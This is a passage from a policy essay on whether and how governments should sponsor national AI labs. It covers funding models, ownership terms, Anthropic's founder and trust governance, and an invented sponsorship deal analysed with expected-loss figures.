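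The argument is more plausible in Britain, France or India, where labs attract much less investment, but their governments' budgets are small too. The £500 million available to Britain's Sovereign AI Unit is less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic has raised. Supporters can reasonably reply that a lab slightly behind the leaders can learn from published research and spend far less, but such a lab would give the country less of the protection that justified sponsoring it.

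Private investors may also neglect work that benefits the public but makes little profit. According to Sitaraman and Parek, advocates of public AI cite managing energy systems, improving education and helping citizens deliberate as examples. But a government can pay for these projects one at a time without choosing a champion.

### One champion, several firms or a public lab

Concentrating support on one company makes sense if a lab needs a minimum amount of compute and talent to be useful.

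The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects that officials would be picking winners. It points out that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, so a government choosing a champion then might have missed them. It also cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who in the late 1970s ran the agency that controlled American airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence over the agency was so entrenched that only abolishing the agency would help passengers.

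A sponsor can reduce this risk by holding a contest and replacing a company that fails, as NASA did with Rocketplane Kistler.

China may be relying less on a single winner than its investment in DeepSeek suggests. In The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang calls it "naive" to see the investment as simple support for a national champion. Zhang says the state runs its technology industry like a digital platform, attracting companies with subsidies, regulating how they deal with each other and making it hard for them to leave. DeepSeek can be a champion and also part of this plan. Spreading support across labs leaves China less exposed if one fails, but it does not give the labs more freedom, because they still cannot easily leave.

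With a public lab, the government would avoid paying a private champion. The commentator Ezra Klein has proposed a government-developed model that competes with private ones. Sitaraman and Parek warn that hiring dominant companies can entrench them and leave officials with too little expertise to judge what they are buying. A public lab would keep some of that expertise inside the government.

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicts in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a government AI model would be obsolete before it was finished. He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website, and argues that politicians would fight over where to put the data centres and which newspapers the model should trust. He adds that the state would have to match the salaries the richest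 technology companies pay.

These are good reasons to doubt that a government could run a lab at the frontier, but they apply less to smaller public projects. New York State's Empire AI, for example, pays for a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo and lets scientists at partner universities guide technical decisions. Sitaraman and Parek think such networks are valuable for research with no clear route to profit, though the networks would have to be enormous to compete with companies for staff and equipment.

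### An allied project

Belfield proposes a frontier project led by the United States and shared with its allies and leading companies. Partners would split the cost and contribute what they have, such as Dutch chip-making equipment, Taiwanese chips, British and Canadian researchers, or cheap French electricity. Belfield's template is the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access to the aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

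Belfield ranks three ways of building advanced AI, with 1 as the best:

| Aim | Private companies | One national government | US-led allied project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgments and do not show how large the differences are. An allied project comes first in five of the seven rows, but it would still be a bad plan if governments would never agree to it.

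The plan Belfield described in 2024 looks less feasible now. The June 2026 order made no exception for allies, so they have reason to ask for more than a promise of access. They might want copies of the models in their own data centres, which Washington would probably resist for fear of theft. The allies could build something without the United States, but Belfield considers this second best, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

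### Do the gains exceed the costs?

TSMC and SpaceX repaid their sponsors many times over, but a government choosing a lab today cannot know whether its choice will do the same. It should also count only the gains that would not have happened anyway. Suppose a £2 billion programme gives a lab a 10 per cent chance of bringing the country benefits worth £30 billion, an expected benefit of £3 billion. If the lab had a 4 per cent chance without help, the programme adds only 6 percentage points, worth £1.8 billion, which is less than it cost.

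Sponsorship may also create a company that the government is unwilling to let fail. Zhang recalls that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused controversy in 2025 by suggesting a federal "backstop" to help finance the company's computing infrastructure. A rescue could cost far more than the original support. Paying in stages limits that cost only if ministers are willing to let the lab close.

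The case for sponsorship is weakest in the United States, which already has several well-funded labs. It is stronger for a middle-sized country that fears losing access, has a promising lab and can limit its losses. Even there, shared computing centres and open contracts may provide much of the benefit.

### Should a lab be independent?

A government that sponsors a lab has to decide how much control to seek in return. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders argues for a great deal of control. He objects to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of the technology, and proposes a one-time tax that AI companies would pay with 50 per cent of their stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an independent commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions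 that hurt the public.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, warns that the bill would slow innovation. It also points out that companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares, which affects how much control the government would get. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more to the government, the government would own a third of it. The company would have to issue 100 new shares to give the government half.

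Private control also has legitimacy problems. Belfield argues that a company could make decisions affecting all of humanity with little guarantee that it would share the benefits, while competition pushes it to release models quickly. A company's internal safeguards may not help much. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, but the episode still showed how hard it can be for a board to use its legal powers.

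Opponents of state control argue that it would concentrate even more power. The R Street Institute says the Trump administration obtained stakes or golden shares in a dozen companies within a year. It fears that officials with a similar hold over AI labs would influence the information people get from AI models. It quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free-speech organisation, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself."

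R Street supports its warning by citing Brendan Carr, the head of the US communications regulator, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran. Carr used regulatory powers rather than a government shareholding, so the example is better evidence that officials will pressure the media than that public ownership causes such pressure.

Control by a national government could also worsen a race between states. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a project in which the US government races to dominate AI. They rate the risks of war, loss of control of AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high, but the risk of misuse by others as low, because the government could keep its models out of terrorists' hands. They also rate lightly regulated private development as high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium-risk for war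 and authoritarian rule. They favor an international ability to halt dangerous AI work instead. The national project they consider goes much further than sponsoring a lab, and a British or Indian champion would add little to the race between the United States and China.

The best reason to protect a lab's independence is to keep a small group of officials from controlling a powerful technology. This reason applies whether or not people trust the lab's managers, but it does not justify exempting the lab from the law. A legislature can require every lab to test dangerous models, and courts can review how officials apply the rule. But neither the legislature nor the courts oversee a private request from officials to a lab that fears losing its grant. Protective terms should therefore block that kind of pressure and leave general safety rules alone.

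### Terms that limit money and ownership

Non-voting shares protect a lab's control over its ownership, and indirectly its choice of leaders. They let taxpayers share in the profits without giving ministers a vote on a sale or on the board. Anthropic's non-voting shares, called Class N, carry the same economic rights as its ordinary shares. Amazon and Google hold some of them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. DeepSeek denied most of its state investors a vote by putting those investors into partnerships. Without a vote, however, the public loses one way to stop a harmful decision.

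A government with non-voting shares can still pressure the lab by threatening not to invest again. The terms also need to cover resale. Anthropic's Class N shares, for example, become voting shares if their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A state holding similar shares could sell them to a friendly businessman, who could then vote.

Opening support to several firms mainly protects a lab's decisions about research and customers. If any lab that meets published criteria can get compute, officials cannot easily withhold it from one whose policies they dislike. But money may go to weaker labs, or no lab may get enough. A determined government can also write criteria that only its favourite meets, for example by requiring a data centre of a certain size in a certain region.

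Equal treatment does not guarantee independence either. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, attributes to Altman the idea that every leading lab should give the government a 5 per cent stake. Under that arrangement, the government would gain an interest in all of them at once.

A limit on the state's share of a lab's revenue or compute helps the lab refuse unwelcome customers, uses and research projects, because it could survive without the government. But ministries may have to stop buying a good product when the lab reaches the limit, which is a disadvantage for the public. The limit should include purchases through contractors, or the government can use them to avoid it. Even then, officials can frighten a lab's private customers, as the Pentagon did when it threatened companies that dealt with Anthropic.

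Fixed end dates stop a government's special rights over a lab from becoming permanent. When those rights expire, the lab can regain control over its research, staff, customers or ownership, depending on what the agreement covers. But if the support also has an end date, officials gain power over the lab as renewal approaches. A better arrangement commits the support for the whole period and ends the state's vetoes automatically, whether or not the support continues. However, the public could then lose its say just as the lab's models become more dangerous, and the government can get around the deadline by offering new money only if the lab extends the vetoes.

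### Terms that limit what officials can ask

Published conditions can protect all four kinds of decision, because journalists, rivals and members of parliament can see what the state has asked for. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a public memorandum with California's attorney general, who was acting as a regulator rather than a sponsor. It confirmed that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of the commercial company, can appoint and remove all of that company's directors. It also gave the foundation's safety committee the power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

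The memorandum shows that a state can strengthen a lab's safeguards openly and without taking over its daily decisions. Outsiders still cannot easily check how well the arrangement works. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies like OpenAI do not have to disclose much and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board.

Publishing the conditions of sponsorship can reveal security weaknesses to foreign spies, so some conditions may have to go to a parliamentary committee instead. Officials could also avoid disclosure by making informal requests by telephone. An agreement could require the lab to record every such request and publish the list after six months, but a lab that wants to please its sponsor may leave some out.

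An agreed list of permitted uses protects the lab's control over who uses its models and for what. For example, a lab might let the police use its models to search documents but not to identify people at protests. The government gives up some flexibility and may need a second supplier for emergencies. It can also evade the list by interpreting it broadly, especially on secret networks, where the lab cannot see what users are doing. An inspector with a security clearance could check how the models are used there, if the agreement grants access to the records.

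Independent arbitration can make the other terms enforceable. If ministers break the agreement, arbitrators can order compensation without judging whether the lab's policy was wise. This protects whichever of the four decisions the contract covers. Taxpayers would have to pay the compensation, and unelected arbitrators would settle disputes with serious public consequences. A government could refuse to pay, but the lab can guard against this by having a year's support placed in an account the arbitrators control. The government could also wait until the agreement expires, or use a national security law that the arbitrators have no power to review.

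### Founder and trust control at Anthropic

A lab can also give control of its board to founders or trustees. Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, does both. Its seven co-founders jointly hold the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it choose four of the seven directors. The founders control the election of the other three through their share.

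Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many shares they own. A government that bought a tenth of the ordinary shares would get about 5 per cent of the vote, and the founders could still outvote a government that bought all of them. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders lose their share of the vote once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover difficult.

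The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust would first choose one of five directors and later a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested".

The trust has four of the board's seven seats but does not fully control one of them. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for that seat and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. Losing that seat would leave the trust without a majority, which is probably why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

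It is also unclear who could abolish the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the listing, that a large majority of Anthropic's investors could do so. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such power in the company's founding document as it stood in early October and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

The structure protects well against a government buying control, and gives some protection to the choice of leaders and research. If the trust's share passed to someone with other aims, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules. But the structure did nothing to stop the June export order or the Pentagon's designation, because both affected customers rather than votes.

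Its drawback for the public is that hardly anyone outside can remove the people in charge. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

A determined government would put pressure on people instead of buying shares. It could investigate founders, restrict their travel or appeal to their patriotism, and it would need to persuade only a few of them. Anthropic's trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Their experience may help the company resist improper demands, but it could also make them more sympathetic to the government's view.

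### An invented deal

Suppose a middle-sized country wants to sponsor a lab that earns £600 million a year from private customers, half of it abroad, and uses £400 million of compute a year. The government offers £200 million in contracts and £150 million of compute each year for five years, plus £500 million for a tenth of the shares. The package costs £2.25 billion.

The lab negotiates protective terms. The state's shares carry no votes, and the founders keep control of the board. Rival labs can apply for compute on the same terms. The state may provide no more than 20 per cent of the lab's revenue and 25 per cent of its compute. These limits reduce the compute to £100 million and the contracts to £150 million a year, because 150 / (600 + 150) = 20 per cent. The lab's package now costs £1.75 billion.

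The government and the lab publish their agreement, which lists forbidden uses and sends disputes to arbitrators. In return, the government gets a veto over any sale to a foreign buyer. All its special rights end after five years.

In the second year, ministers ask the lab to let the police use its model in a way the agreement forbids. Agreeing would cost the lab £80 million, because some private customers would leave. The lab estimates a 30 per cent chance that the government will retaliate if the lab refuses. Half of its revenue from any customer is profit, and it would need two years to replace lost support or sales. Without the limits, losing the support would therefore cost (½ × 200 + 150) × 2 = £500 million. If the lab can go to arbitration, it has a 60 per cent chance of full compensation.

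| Situation | Loss if the government retaliates | Expected loss from refusing | Lab's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits or arbitration | £500 million | £150 million | Agrees |
| Limits only | £350 million | £105 million | Agrees |
| Arbitration only | £500 million | £60 million | Refuses |
| Limits and arbitration | £350 million | £42 million | Refuses |
| Both, but ministers threaten not to renew in year five | £350 million | £105 million | Agrees |
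| Both, but ministers block foreign sales under export law | £300 million | £90 million | Agrees |

In this example, arbitration, not the limits, changes the lab's decision. The limits also cost the lab £75 million a year in lost profit and extra compute. They matter mainly at renewal, when arbitration no longer helps, and then only for demands that would cost the lab between £105 million and £150 million.

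A gradual reduction in support would help more at that point. If the agreement halved support in the fourth year, and the lab replaced the missing half by the fifth, a refusal to renew would cost the lab £175 million. Its expected loss would fall to about £53 million, and it would refuse the police request. The country would get less from its champion in the final years, but it would find out whether the lab could survive without help.

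No clause in the agreement removes the risk from export law. The lab can reduce its exposure by selling more at home, though it would then depend more on domestic politics. Ministers could also pressure the founders personally, or the lab might drop a sensitive project before anyone asked it to.

The public also bears some risk, because the government's veto over a foreign sale ends after five years and the founders could then sell the lab abroad. Taxpayers would receive a tenth of the price, but the country would lose the domestic lab it had paid for.
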